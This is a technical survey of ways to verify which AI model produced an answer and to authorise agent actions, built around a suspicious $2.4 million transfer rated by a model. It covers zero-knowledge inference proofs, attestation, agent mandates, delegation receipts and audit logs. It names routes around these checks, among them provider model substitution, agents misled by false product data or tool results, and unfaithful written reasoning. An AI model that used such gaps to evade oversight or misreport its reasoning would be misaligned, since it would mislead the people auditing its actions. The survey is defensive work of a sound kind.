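A client without the weights can still compare the statistics of many answers, as Zhang and colleagues did in their audit of resellers. Song cites a study in which such tests failed when the provider substituted another model in 20% of requests or fewer. These tests also measure the service as a whole, so they can't establish which model rated transfer 8841.

Recomputation suits open models that a company rents from a host. The company can keep its own copy of the weights and recheck a random sample of answers, plus every rating that supports a large payment.

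### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The provider first publishes a *commitment* C to M's weights w, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each answer y to a request x, it then proves:

- there are weights w such that C = Commit(w) and y = M_w(x)

The company can check this with only C, x, y and the proof, without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker or an auditor. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid proof for an answer that the committed weights don't give.

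The difficulty is the amount of computation required, because the provider must convert every step of the model's arithmetic into equations and prove that they hold. Song lists earlier systems, including one that took 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. A newer system, FlashProve, handled a model with 400 billion parameters, using about 72 times the GPU time that an ordinary deployment needs to process the same text. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing system, attributes FlashProve to Anthropic and identifies the model as Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

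Some systems reduce the work by giving up secrecy. *Sable* reproduces a model's arithmetic bit for bit, but its main proof isn't zero-knowledge and is meant for auditors of open models. *Sable* estimates that such proofs would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses.

### When the proof is about a different model

Proof systems work with whole numbers, and floating-point rounding is awkward to express in them. Many therefore prove the output of an integer version of the model, with whole-number weights and activations, but the provider's GPUs normally run the floating-point version. Suppose M's scores for the next word are 10.02 for "low" and 10.01 for "high". The integer version might reverse that order. The provider could then prove only "high risk", even though it honestly ran M and sent the company "low risk".

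*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen parts of a computation for models of up to 70 billion parameters. It states that a proof about its integer reference model is not evidence that an earlier floating-point run took place. According to Song, the reference model chose the same next token as the floating-point model about 85% of the time. If each token matched independently at that rate, about 4% of 20-token answers would match completely. A provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model to customers, but it would have to change its production system.

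Failed proofs also cause a privacy problem, because whether a proof succeeds depends on activations that the provider wants to hide. Song calculates that even if proofs failed for only about one honest response in a million, someone who sent a million requests would learn something about the model's hidden values.

The commitment must also cover more than the main weights. The published hashes in *Seal, Then Sample* cover the linear weights and the scaling data. A registry has to fix the tokenizer, the rule for choosing tokens, the software version and some remaining parameters. Otherwise the provider could change one of these and still point to the same hashes.

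### FlashProve-Next

FlashProve-Next (November 2026) aims to prove what the GPUs actually computed. Despite the name, it comes from Liang Song, an independent researcher, and not from FlashProve's developers. A proof involves these steps:

1. The provider publishes an identifier that commits to the deployed weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts, the sampling rule and a maximum rounding error for each kind of operation. It proves once that this commitment is well formed.
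2. The model serves requests in floating point as usual, while additional software records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation.
3. After the response, the provider commits to the whole recording.
4. A random draw selects some blocks and some generated tokens. It comes either from a hash of the commitment or from a seed that the client releases only after it has received the commitment.
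5. For each selected block, the provider proves that the recorded output is within the permitted rounding error of the exact result for the recorded input.
6. The client checks the proof on an ordinary processor.

Each check in step 5 starts from the input the GPU used, so rounding errors don't build up from one block to the next as they do in an integer copy of the model. The checks have to be fine-grained. When Song reduced the same weights to 8-bit precision, checking whole layers flagged 3% of the computation, while checking individual matrix multiplications flagged 68%.

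If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random draws all miss it with probability:

- P(miss) = (1 − σ)^k

The default settings use σ = 0.5 and k = 105, so the chance of a miss is 2^−105. If the draw comes from a hash, a dishonest provider could keep making new commitments until it gets a lucky draw. Song allows for 2^64 attempts, which leaves a chance of 2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41. Separate sets of draws cover processing the request, generating the answer and choosing tokens, for a total of 315 draws. With a seed from the client, retrying is much harder, and 153 draws keep the risk below about one in a million.

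These settings are meant to catch a provider that swaps or compresses the whole model. They tolerate errors in just under half of the computation and just under half of the generated tokens, and Song excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee. But changing a single word can change a fraud rating. Suppose M generates 2,000 tokens, most of them hidden reasoning, and the provider changes only the one that reads "high". If the draws are uniform, 105 of them miss that token about 95% of the time. Even the strictest setting in the paper, with 691 draws for tokens, misses it about 71% of the time. A version meant for decisions could always check the tokens that state the rating.

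Song's complete proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 153 draws, took 570 seconds, 103 times as long as generating the answer. The client verified it in about 11 seconds. The one-time setup proof took about an hour on a smaller GPU. A proof for a model with 4 billion parameters took 273 seconds, but with only six draws. For a 30-billion-parameter model, Song tested just one component, in a test that revealed parts of the weights and wasn't tied to the answer the client received. A company might accept a ten-minute wait before sending $2.4 million, but nobody has measured how long this design would take with a frontier model.

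To limit the work of proving, Song proposes that providers commit to every response but prove only 1% of them. If a provider can't predict which responses it will have to prove, substituting another model in 300 of them has a 95% chance of leading to at least one check. This is a real deterrent, whereas a signature alone doesn't make discovery any more likely. But any particular rating, such as the one for transfer 8841, would probably never get a proof unless the company could ask for one.

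The tests, though limited, support the design. The verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 dishonest or malformed ones, including cases with compressed weights, a changed hidden prompt and an edited reply. None of the about 3.8 million blocks and rows from honest runs of five models exceeded the permitted rounding error. However, the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, produced errors up to 39 times the permitted level in some operations. An honest provider would have to change those settings, which would reduce its throughput by 1 to 3%. Recording the computation reduced throughput by another 1 to 13% in tests with the 4-billion-parameter model.

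The security claims depend on several cryptographic assumptions. A proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, has verified much of the protocol, but not that the program implements it correctly. The proof of secrecy for the version with the 570-second result is also unfinished. All the measurements are Song's own, so FlashProve-Next is best seen as an ambitious prototype.

The proof also doesn't establish when or where the computation happened. Song claims only that the provider has a valid recording, which the provider could have computed after sending the answer. Doing so wouldn't save money, because it would cost at least as much as honest service. Still, resolving a dispute about timing requires other evidence.

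### The methods compared

| | Trusted hardware | Recomputation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the verifier trusts | Chip makers, the people with physical access, and the reviewers of the code | Whoever reruns the model | The cryptography and the proof software |
| What it reveals | Hashes of the weights, input and output | Weights, full context and seed, to whoever reruns the model | The commitment and size limits, if the proof hides everything else |
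| Cost | Usually a few percent, up to 15% for single requests | One fast pass for each answer checked | Roughly 70 to 100 times normal computation |
| Closed weights | Yes, but the provider supplies the expected hash | Only through an auditor with the weights | Yes, but so far only small models when the proof covers the floating-point run |
| Spoofing that remains | Reports signed with an extracted key, or code that hashes one model and runs another | Text by another model if the seed isn't fixed, and changes smaller than the noise | Differences between the integer and served models, or changes below the threshold |

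For a closed model, trusted hardware is the only one of these methods with low enough overhead for everyday use, but it also depends most on who runs the data center. The methods can be combined. For example, an auditor could rerun a closed model inside a TEE so that the provider wouldn't have to show the auditor its weights.

All three tie an answer to particular weights, but none shows how good those weights are. Hollow-LLM, a study Song cites, found that a model can appear large while many of its weights do almost nothing. A proof would confirm that such a model ran, even if the customer had paid for a much more capable one.

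### What providers offer

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates how ready 20 methods of governing AI systems in use are, based mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon saved on May 22, 2026. Four of them concern evidence about a model's answers:

| Method | Readiness | What the four companies offered |
|---|---|---|
| Attested inference in a TEE | Two to three years away | Google and Amazon rent out protected machines, but none of the four offers attestation through its model API |
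| Certificate for each answer, backed by hardware | Five to ten years away | Nothing |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Five to ten years away | Nothing |
| Signed reasoning or tool calls | Available | Anthropic and Google |

The signatures in the last row only let the provider's API confirm that M's earlier reasoning is genuine when a client sends it back with the next request. Ansari notes that third parties can't use these signatures to verify where the text came from, so the receiving bank can't rely on them.

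Ansari attributes the lack of attested inference to vendors' product decisions, not missing technology. The low overhead that Duddu and He measured supports this view, at least for models that fit on one GPU. The readiness ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 methods and agreed on five. Ansari also concludes that no method is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources, which is consistent with the attacks on attestation keys.

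Ansari mentions demonstrations of zero-knowledge proofs only for small models, but FlashProve has since handled a model with 400 billion parameters. One of the four surveyed companies is therefore working on provable inference, and model size alone is no longer the obstacle. However, FlashProve is an open-source library, and its demonstration used a compressed copy of Meta's open model. It doesn't let a customer check an answer from Claude, Anthropic's own model.

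A company that needs an attested fraud rating today can run an open model on a rented confidential machine and give the bank the attestations. Ansari's survey covers only four large vendors, and smaller hosts may already sell this as a finished service.

### Correct computation and sound reasoning

Like a provider's signature, these methods can't show that a rating is right. If M makes a mistake, a TEE still attests the output, a second run repeats the mistake, and a zero-knowledge proof confirms that M produced the output. Song also excludes the truth of external tool results, so a proof can cover a rating based on a supplier database that contained the thief's account number.

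Reading M's reasoning doesn't fully solve this problem. Ansari distinguishes between exposing a model's written reasoning and showing that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Research has found that written reasoning is sometimes unfaithful. M might cite the supplier's long payment history when something else in the invoice determined the rating. FlashProve-Next can cover the hidden reasoning tokens, but it proves only that M generated them under the committed sampling rule.

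The company may receive only a summary of M's reasoning, which is all OpenAI's API provided in May 2026. In Song's design, a summary written by another model needs its own commitment, because a proof about M doesn't cover it.

The company can test M's judgment by running it on past transfers whose outcomes are known and counting the frauds it misses. A verified weight hash ties those results to the model that rated transfer 8841. However, the results apply only to transfers and invoices like those in the test, and a thief has good reason to send something different.

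## Linking the records and verifying them

Suppose the payment system receives three signed records with transfer 8841, a $2.4 million payment: approvals from the controller and the treasurer, and an attestation of model M's answer, "low risk". All three can be genuine even if they don't concern the same transfer. M may have given that answer about transfer 8839, a $4,000 payment to a supplier the company has used for years. If someone files that attestation with the two approvals, an auditor who checks only signatures will conclude that both officers approved a $2.4 million payment that M had rated low risk.

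Even a record that names the right transfer can mislead. Suppose M rated transfer 8841 low risk on Monday, but the treasurer refused to sign. On Tuesday the agent tries again with a new invoice, and M rates the transfer high risk. Monday's attestation still names 8841, so anyone who wants the payment to go through has a reason to attach it to Tuesday's approvals.

### Tying the rating and the approvals together

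The protection consists of a shared action digest, a shared identifier for the attempt, and a hash of the earlier record inside each later one. Schrock's signed context has no field for a model's rating, but the action object can have extra parameters, so a company could build the links like this:

- t = the description of the transfer
- n = the authorization instance that the payment system issued for this attempt
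- a = M's attestation, in which the provider signs M's answer and the hash of a request containing t, n and the invoice
- d = SHA-256(JCS(t with SHA-256(a) added))
- each approver signs a context containing d and n

The request hash ties the rating to this transfer and this attempt, so the ratings for transfer 8839 and Monday's attempt both fail verification. The action object contains the attestation's hash, so once the officers have signed, nobody can replace an unfavorable rating with a better one without changing d. After the money goes out, the payment system can sign a record of the outcome containing the hashes of both approvals.

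M's request has to contain the full description of the transfer. If it contained only a digest, someone could send M the digest of 8841 with the details of 8839. M could not detect the mismatch, and the provider would still correctly sign the request. The verifier therefore rebuilds the request from the transfer it is about to execute and compares the hashes.

Schrock's draft allows a separate file next to a receipt that lists the hashes of related records, but treats it as an untrusted index because anyone could have written it. Each listed record must therefore contain the digests of the receipt and the action itself, and the verifier must check that record under keys the verifier chose.

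Linking is harder when the records come from different products. Two formats may describe the same transfer with different fields, so their digests differ even though nobody changed either record. Schrock requires the verifier to choose the rule that translates one format into the other, and to treat the translation as inconclusive if it loses information, such as the transfer number.

### Mandates and the Agent Authenticator

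An approval needs someone to read a card and respond within minutes, so an agent that reorders stock at night needs permission that someone signed earlier. This permission is a *mandate*, a human-signed statement of what an agent may do, within stated limits and until a stated time. The person signs it before anyone knows the exact action, so a second signature has to tie each action to the mandate.

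*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) describes such a scheme for agents that write code and operate cloud services. The paper presents a design without a full implementation, so it has no measurements, and its security analysis is informal.

The Agent Authenticator is a program that runs apart from the agent and signs on its behalf. It has a separate key for each service, ideally in secure hardware. The mandate specifies the agent's key, the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, the minimum protection for the key, whether the agent may delegate, and an expiry time. The approver signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey, using the mandate's hash as the challenge.

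When the agent wants to act, the Agent Authenticator checks the mandate and signs the action together with the mandate's hash, the service's challenge and a counter. The runtime supplies the service's address from the live connection. A misled model therefore can't choose which service the signature is for. Two flags replace the presence and verification flags of a passkey:

- mb: the agent is acting within its mandate
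- ha: a human approved this specific action

A nightly stock order would have only the mb flag. Publishing a software package could also require the ha flag, in which case the approver's passkey must sign the hash of that action's data. The service must verify this signature because the ha flag alone is only the Agent Authenticator's claim.

Ganesan also defines assurance levels, so that services don't have to interpret every manufacturer's hardware reports:

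| Level | Protection of the agent's keys |
|---|---|
| AL3 | A trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code |
| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, but no isolation of other software on the host |
| AL1 | A key store without hardware isolation, or only a cloud platform's identity for the program |
| AL0 | Software only |

The levels don't measure human involvement. An action at AL3 with only mb set was signed with a well-protected key, but nobody looked at the action beforehand. A service can require both kinds of protection. Ganesan's example policy requires AL2 and human approval for publishing.

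On a laptop, secure hardware prevents anyone from copying the key, but most operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. The Agent Authenticator checks this in software, but an attacker with administrator rights could defeat the check and obtain signatures for anything the mandate allows. Actions that require ha would still be safe if the approver's passkey is on a separate phone and the approver reads the request.

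### Passing authority to another agent

If the mandate allows it, an agent can hand part of its task to another agent. Ganesan requires the child mandate to be no wider than its parent:

- services(child) ⊆ services(parent)
- actions(child) ⊆ actions(parent)
- expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent)
- minimum level(child) ≥ minimum level(parent)

These rules compare each child mandate with its parent, so they don't limit what several children do together. If a mandate allows spending of up to $500 and the agent gives two helpers child mandates for $500 each, both pass, but total spending can reach $1,000 unless the verifiers share a running total.

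Schrock's draft applies the same principle to people who approve on someone else's behalf. A delegate may approve only what both the delegation and the principal's authority cover at the time of signing. If the controller's limit falls from $3 million to $1 million, the controller's delegate can no longer approve transfer 8841 either. The draft recommends limiting delegation chains to two links.

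The verifier also needs evidence that each delegation took place. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) propose proofs that a request satisfies a policy. They point out that a proof from the last agent in a chain doesn't show that anyone gave that agent its authority, and they leave the problem to future work.

One answer comes from McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance*, an individual draft for OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing access tokens. Each authorization server that adds an agent to the chain can sign a receipt for that step, and the token carries the receipts along. Several fields prevent false combinations:

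| Field | What it stops |
|---|---|
| Hash of the next older receipt | Someone replaces or reorders a step |
| Identifier of the token issued at that step | Someone takes a receipt from another token that lists the same agents |
| Completeness flag in the current token | Someone leaves out the receipts for part of the chain |

One person can have different account names in different systems, so the draft lets older receipts name a different user. As a result, a receipt from an unrelated user's chain could fit if the same agent appears in both chains. McGuinness requires recipients either to confirm that the names belong to the same person or to leave those older receipts out of authorization decisions.

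### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates for shopping. Its version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases that an agent makes while the user is away, according to Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*. Each purchase has two mandates. The checkout mandate gives the merchant evidence that the user authorized the purchase, and the payment mandate gives the payment companies evidence that the user authorized the payment. Both contain the hash of the checkout that the merchant signed:

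- checkout_hash = transaction_id = Hash(merchant's signed checkout)

This hash works as a shared action digest. If someone presents a payment mandate with a different shopping cart, the hashes don't match.

| | User present | User away |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The exact purchase | Limits on the purchase, and the agent's public key |
| Who signs the exact purchase | The user, or a trusted provider of the agent | The agent, with its own key |
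| Additional check | None | The purchase is within the limits, and the signature comes from the approved key |

The evidence for an unattended purchase shows that someone allowed purchases of this kind, but not that anyone saw the cart. The evidence of the user's permission can also be weaker than it looks, because AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key instead of the user's. The bank then has to rely on that company's claim that the user consented.

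According to *PCM*, the mandates in Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and in AP2 are signed credentials that record who authorized a purchase, under which constraints and until when. Both use the SD-JWT format, which lets the holder reveal some signed fields and withhold others. A verifier should therefore refuse a mandate if the holder withholds a limit the verifier has to check.

### What the 2026 analyses found

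Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, used Tamarin to model AP2 and three other protocols, called x402, MPP and ACP. Such protocols already carry a lot of traffic, and x402 alone reported more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period. The researchers assumed that the agent may change details, repeat requests or choose the wrong service. Many of their checks have this form:

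- if an effect with details γ occurs, the required earlier step with the same γ must have occurred

For example, the payment for an item must settle before the merchant delivers it. A payment and a delivery can each be valid and still violate this condition, because nothing requires them to be for the same item.

Of the 86 cases the researchers checked, 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the models, and 40 were previously undocumented inconsistencies. For each violation they kept, the researchers added the missing link to the model and confirmed that the property then held. They also validated ten of the findings outside the formal models, for example with working code. The 40 findings come from cases the researchers selected in four protocols, so they don't give a failure rate for AP2 or any other protocol. A product may also close a gap that its specification leaves open. But the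 repairs are good evidence that missing links caused these problems, since the researchers added only what each property needed.

Aviv and colleagues examined what happens before anyone signs. They listed 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high in at least one of five ways to deploy the protocol. No complete public deployment was available, so they demonstrated all eight on a system they built. These tests show that the problems are possible but not how common they are.

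Their most important finding is that a purchase can have valid mandates without reflecting what the user wanted. Signatures protect a mandate only after someone signs it, and they don't cover the product descriptions, tool results and messages from other agents that influence its contents before then. An agent misled by false product information may buy a poor product that satisfies every limit in the mandate. Narrow limits help. A mandate for "running shoes for up to $120" leaves the agent far more room for error than one for a particular model and size from one of two named shops.

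A signed mandate can still be reused or used in the wrong context. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) notes that agents use mandates outside any lasting user session, so it proposes checks at the moment of execution to prevent such misuse.

### Missing, reordered and backdated records

The simplest protection for a series of records is a hash chain. It links each entry to the one before, which makes it possible to detect removed, changed or reordered entries. However, anyone who controls the log can cut off its latest entries or rewrite the whole chain. Checking one old record against the latest hash also requires every entry in between.

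A transparency log usually avoids this work with a *Merkle tree*, which hashes the records and then combines the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, remains. For four records with hashes h₁ to h₄:

- root = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

To prove that the third record is in the tree, the log supplies h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). The verifier hashes the record, combines the result with these two values and checks that the final hash matches the root. The supplied hashes are called an *inclusion proof*, which needs at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ hashes for N records. The log in Schrock's example has 90,210 entries, so 17 hashes (544 bytes) are enough.

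The log also signs its root and size, which together form a *checkpoint*. Schrock's receipt includes the proof and the checkpoint, so an auditor can check both without contacting the log. The proof for a log with one record is empty, because the root is that record's hash. Verifiers must refuse an empty proof for any larger log. Otherwise they could accept a false checkpoint that has the record's hash as its root and lists any size.

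A dishonest log operator could still show the auditor one tree and the receiving bank another, with valid signatures on both. Independent *witnesses* make this harder. Before signing a checkpoint, a witness verifies the log's signature and checks that the new tree still contains everything in the last tree it accepted. Schrock counts witnesses as independent only if they have separate administrators, keys and points of failure. Comparing checkpoints can prove that two versions conflict, but not that either version is up to date.

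SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is a general architecture for such logs, published by the IETF as RFC 9943 in 2026. A SCITT service registers signed statements and returns receipts, which makes later deletion or conflicting versions detectable. Schrock notes that SCITT deliberately leaves open what a statement means and what authority is behind it. A SCITT receipt for the controller's approval therefore shows that the log contains the approval, but not that the controller had the authority to give it.

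In Ganesan's design, the Agent Authenticator adds an entry to a hash chain whenever it signs or refuses an action, and regularly registers the latest hash with a SCITT service. Each signature also includes the latest hash, so the services the agent uses have their own evidence if someone later rewrites the chain.

Registration also helps to detect backdating. An approval that contains n can't be older than n, and an approval in a witnessed checkpoint can't be newer than that checkpoint:

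- time of issue of n ≤ time of signature ≤ time of the witnessed checkpoint

A record's position in the log shows when someone registered it, which may be long after the event. The hash link is better evidence that M's rating came before the approvals. The officers signed a digest that depends on the attestation, so the attestation must already have existed when they signed.

### Why a log can't show that every action is in it

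Inclusion proofs and witnesses protect only the records that someone registered. If the company never registers a payment, the log remains consistent, so it can be complete only if an action can't happen without a record. Schrock distinguishes three kinds of deployment:

| Deployment | What happens without a valid approval record | Who can get around the check |
|---|---|---|
| Verified execution | The payment system refuses to pay | Whoever controls the payment system |
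| Gated middleware | A layer between the agent and the payment credentials blocks the request | An operator who can change that layer's code |
| Evidence only | The payment goes out | Anyone who can make a payment |

With verified execution and a rule that the record must be in the log before payment, an auditor can compare the bank statement with the log and treat any payment without an entry as evidence that someone bypassed the rule or that it failed. With evidence only, a missing entry may just mean that nobody created a record.

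The Agent Authenticator provides similar coverage for service calls that need its signature. It doesn't monitor local actions such as editing a file, so it labels those records as reports from the runtime. The program sends a regular signed signal to show that it is running, so if an administrator stops it, the signal has a visible gap.

### The verifier's procedure

Before paying, the payment system needs the current policy, the approver directory, the public keys of the provider and the log, its own address, the time and the registered value of n. It must not take any of these from whoever presents the records. The following procedure extends Schrock's eleven steps with checks for the log and for M's rating:

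1. Parse every record strictly, and refuse unknown, missing or duplicate fields. Otherwise two programs might read different amounts from the same record.
2. Recompute d from the stored transfer and compare it with the digest in both approvals. This stops a changed transfer or an approval of a different one.
3. Compare n in both approvals with the registered value. This stops someone from combining approvals from different attempts.
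4. Compare the signed audience with the system's own address, and the signed policy digest with the current policy. This stops approvals meant for another system or given under old rules.
5. Check that the current time is within both validity periods. This stops late use.
6. Verify both signatures and user-verification flags, using keys from the current directory. This stops forged approvals and revoked keys.
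7. Check that the signers are two different people who may approve this transfer under the current policy, and that neither requested it. This stops self-approval and false quorums.
8. Check the evidence of what the approvers saw, if the policy requires it. This stops an approval whose recorded display text doesn't match the transfer.
9. Compare the attestation's hash with the one in the action object, and verify the provider's signature. This stops a substituted or invented rating.
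10. Rebuild M's request from the transfer, n and the stored invoice, and compare its hash with the signed one. This stops a rating from another transfer or attempt.
11. Compare the attested model version and settings with those the policy allows, and check the hardware report or proof if the policy requires one. This stops the use of an unapproved model.
12. Apply the current payment rules to the transfer, M's complete answer and the supplier records. This stops a payment that breaks the rules despite valid signatures.
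13. Register the records with the log and check the inclusion proof. This stops a payment without a record.
14. Mark n as used in one indivisible step, then execute the stored transfer. This stops a second payment.

The payment system refuses to pay if any check fails. If no check fails but the system can't complete one, for example because the directory is offline, the result is "indeterminate" and the system doesn't pay either. It can try again when the directory is back online, if the approvals haven't expired.

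Under this rule, anyone who can disrupt the directory can delay payments. For a $2.4 million transfer, that delay is a smaller risk than paying while the directory is offline, which would let a thief with a revoked key steal the money by causing an outage.

Schrock used Tamarin to verify ten properties of a similar process with two approvers but no model rating. Tamarin found that replay was possible in a version without single use, and that an outdated registry of permissions could pass in a version that didn't require the exact current one. The analysis assumes perfect signatures and doesn't cover errors in the software that parses the records.

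### What an offline check leaves open

Months later, an auditor can recheck the digests, signatures and inclusion proofs without a network connection. Some questions need other evidence:

| Question | Why the saved records aren't enough | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone revoked the controller's key since? | The records are older than the revocation | The current directory |
| Did another payment system use the same approval? | Each system has its own list of used approvals | The other system's records |
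| Did the log show someone else a different history? | Both versions can have valid signatures | Checkpoints from independent witnesses |
| Did the money go to the approved account? | The approval record ends before execution | The bank's records |

Schrock therefore forbids software from describing a receipt as "currently valid" after an offline check. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández similarly point out that even a perfect proof that a request satisfies the policy doesn't show that the system executed that request. The payment system closes this gap for itself by executing its stored copy, but the auditor still has to trust the payment system or check with the bank.

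A stolen key creates doubt about old records, because a thief who steals the controller's key in June can sign a false approval dated March. An approval that was already in a witnessed checkpoint in March remains good evidence. If an approval has no such proof of its date and the verifier needs to know that it was signed before the theft, Schrock requires the result "indeterminate".

Flores's draft on model responses is stricter, because reporting a key as compromised invalidates everything the key ever signed. With a witnessed log, a verifier can keep the older records and reject only those that first appeared after the theft. The company may not know when the theft happened, so the cutoff should be the earliest plausible date.

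Ganesan reduces the problem by signing action records with a *forward-secure* key. The key changes at regular intervals, and someone who steals the current version can't use it to sign records for earlier periods.

The company should store a March approval with the public keys, directory entries, policy text and checkpoint that applied in March, so that the approval remains useful as evidence. Signature algorithms can become insecure over time, so the company should also register old records again under a newer algorithm while the old one is still secure.

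### Proof of correctness instead of origin

Signatures establish where a record came from. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) argues that trust in an action should depend on evidence that it is correct, not on its origin. The agent would attach a *certificate of validity*, which proves that the action satisfies a formal policy. A payment system could then accept a correct payment from an agent it doesn't trust.

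Gabbay translates the policy into arithmetic, where zero means true and any positive number means false:

| Logical statement | Arithmetic version |
|---|---|
| x = y | (x − y)² |
| P and Q | P + Q |
| P or Q | P × Q |

None of these values can be negative. A sum is therefore zero only if both parts are zero, and a product is zero if at least one part is. Suppose the policy requires the account to match the supplier records and the amount to match the invoice:

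- (account − recorded account)² + (amount − invoiced amount)² = 0

If someone raises the amount by $10,000, the left side is at least 100,000,000, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid certificate. The certificate identifies the policy, the action, the public data and the approved settings of the proof system. It also contains a proof that some hidden data w satisfies the translated policy R:

- there is a w such that R(public data, w) = 0

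The invoice could be part of w, so the payment system wouldn't need access to it. For policies that need several steps of calculation, w also has to contain those steps. In one of Gabbay's examples, a table with the correct result 2² = 4 fails because it lacks the step that the result follows from.

The paper presents the mathematics and leaves a practical compiler, performance measurements and policy audits to later work. The prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández gives some idea of the time needed for a small policy. Creating a proof took about 352 milliseconds and verifying it took about 309, including the time to start the program. The proof alone doesn't prevent reuse, so their gateway also keeps a list of used nonces.

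A certificate can be valid even if the policy or data behind it is wrong. If a thief has already changed the account in the supplier records, the expression is zero for the thief's account. The payment system therefore also needs evidence of where those records came from. Gabbay acknowledges that the certificate doesn't show that the policy is wise or that the compiler is free of bugs.

Some rules concern where a record came from, such as whether the controller agreed to a transfer. The transfer's amount and account number cannot show this. A certificate could prove that two valid approvals exist, but the officers would still have to sign those approvals.

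| Evidence | What it proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval record | An approver's key signed this transfer | The approver may have misunderstood it |
| Mandate | The user's key, or a trusted provider's, signed these limits | The limits may not match what the user wanted |
| Model attestation | The signer states that M gave this answer to this request, or hardware or a proof supports that claim | The answer may be wrong |
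| Certificate of validity | The action satisfies the encoded policy for the given data | The policy or data may be wrong, and perhaps nobody approved the action |

Gabbay's paper presents certificates as an addition to signatures and logs, which is more convincing than presenting them as a replacement. Certificates suit rules with definite answers, such as spending limits and account matches. A company might release a $40 payment to a known supplier with only a certificate. The $2.4 million transfer also needs the officers' signatures, because the company's policy makes two people responsible for the decision.
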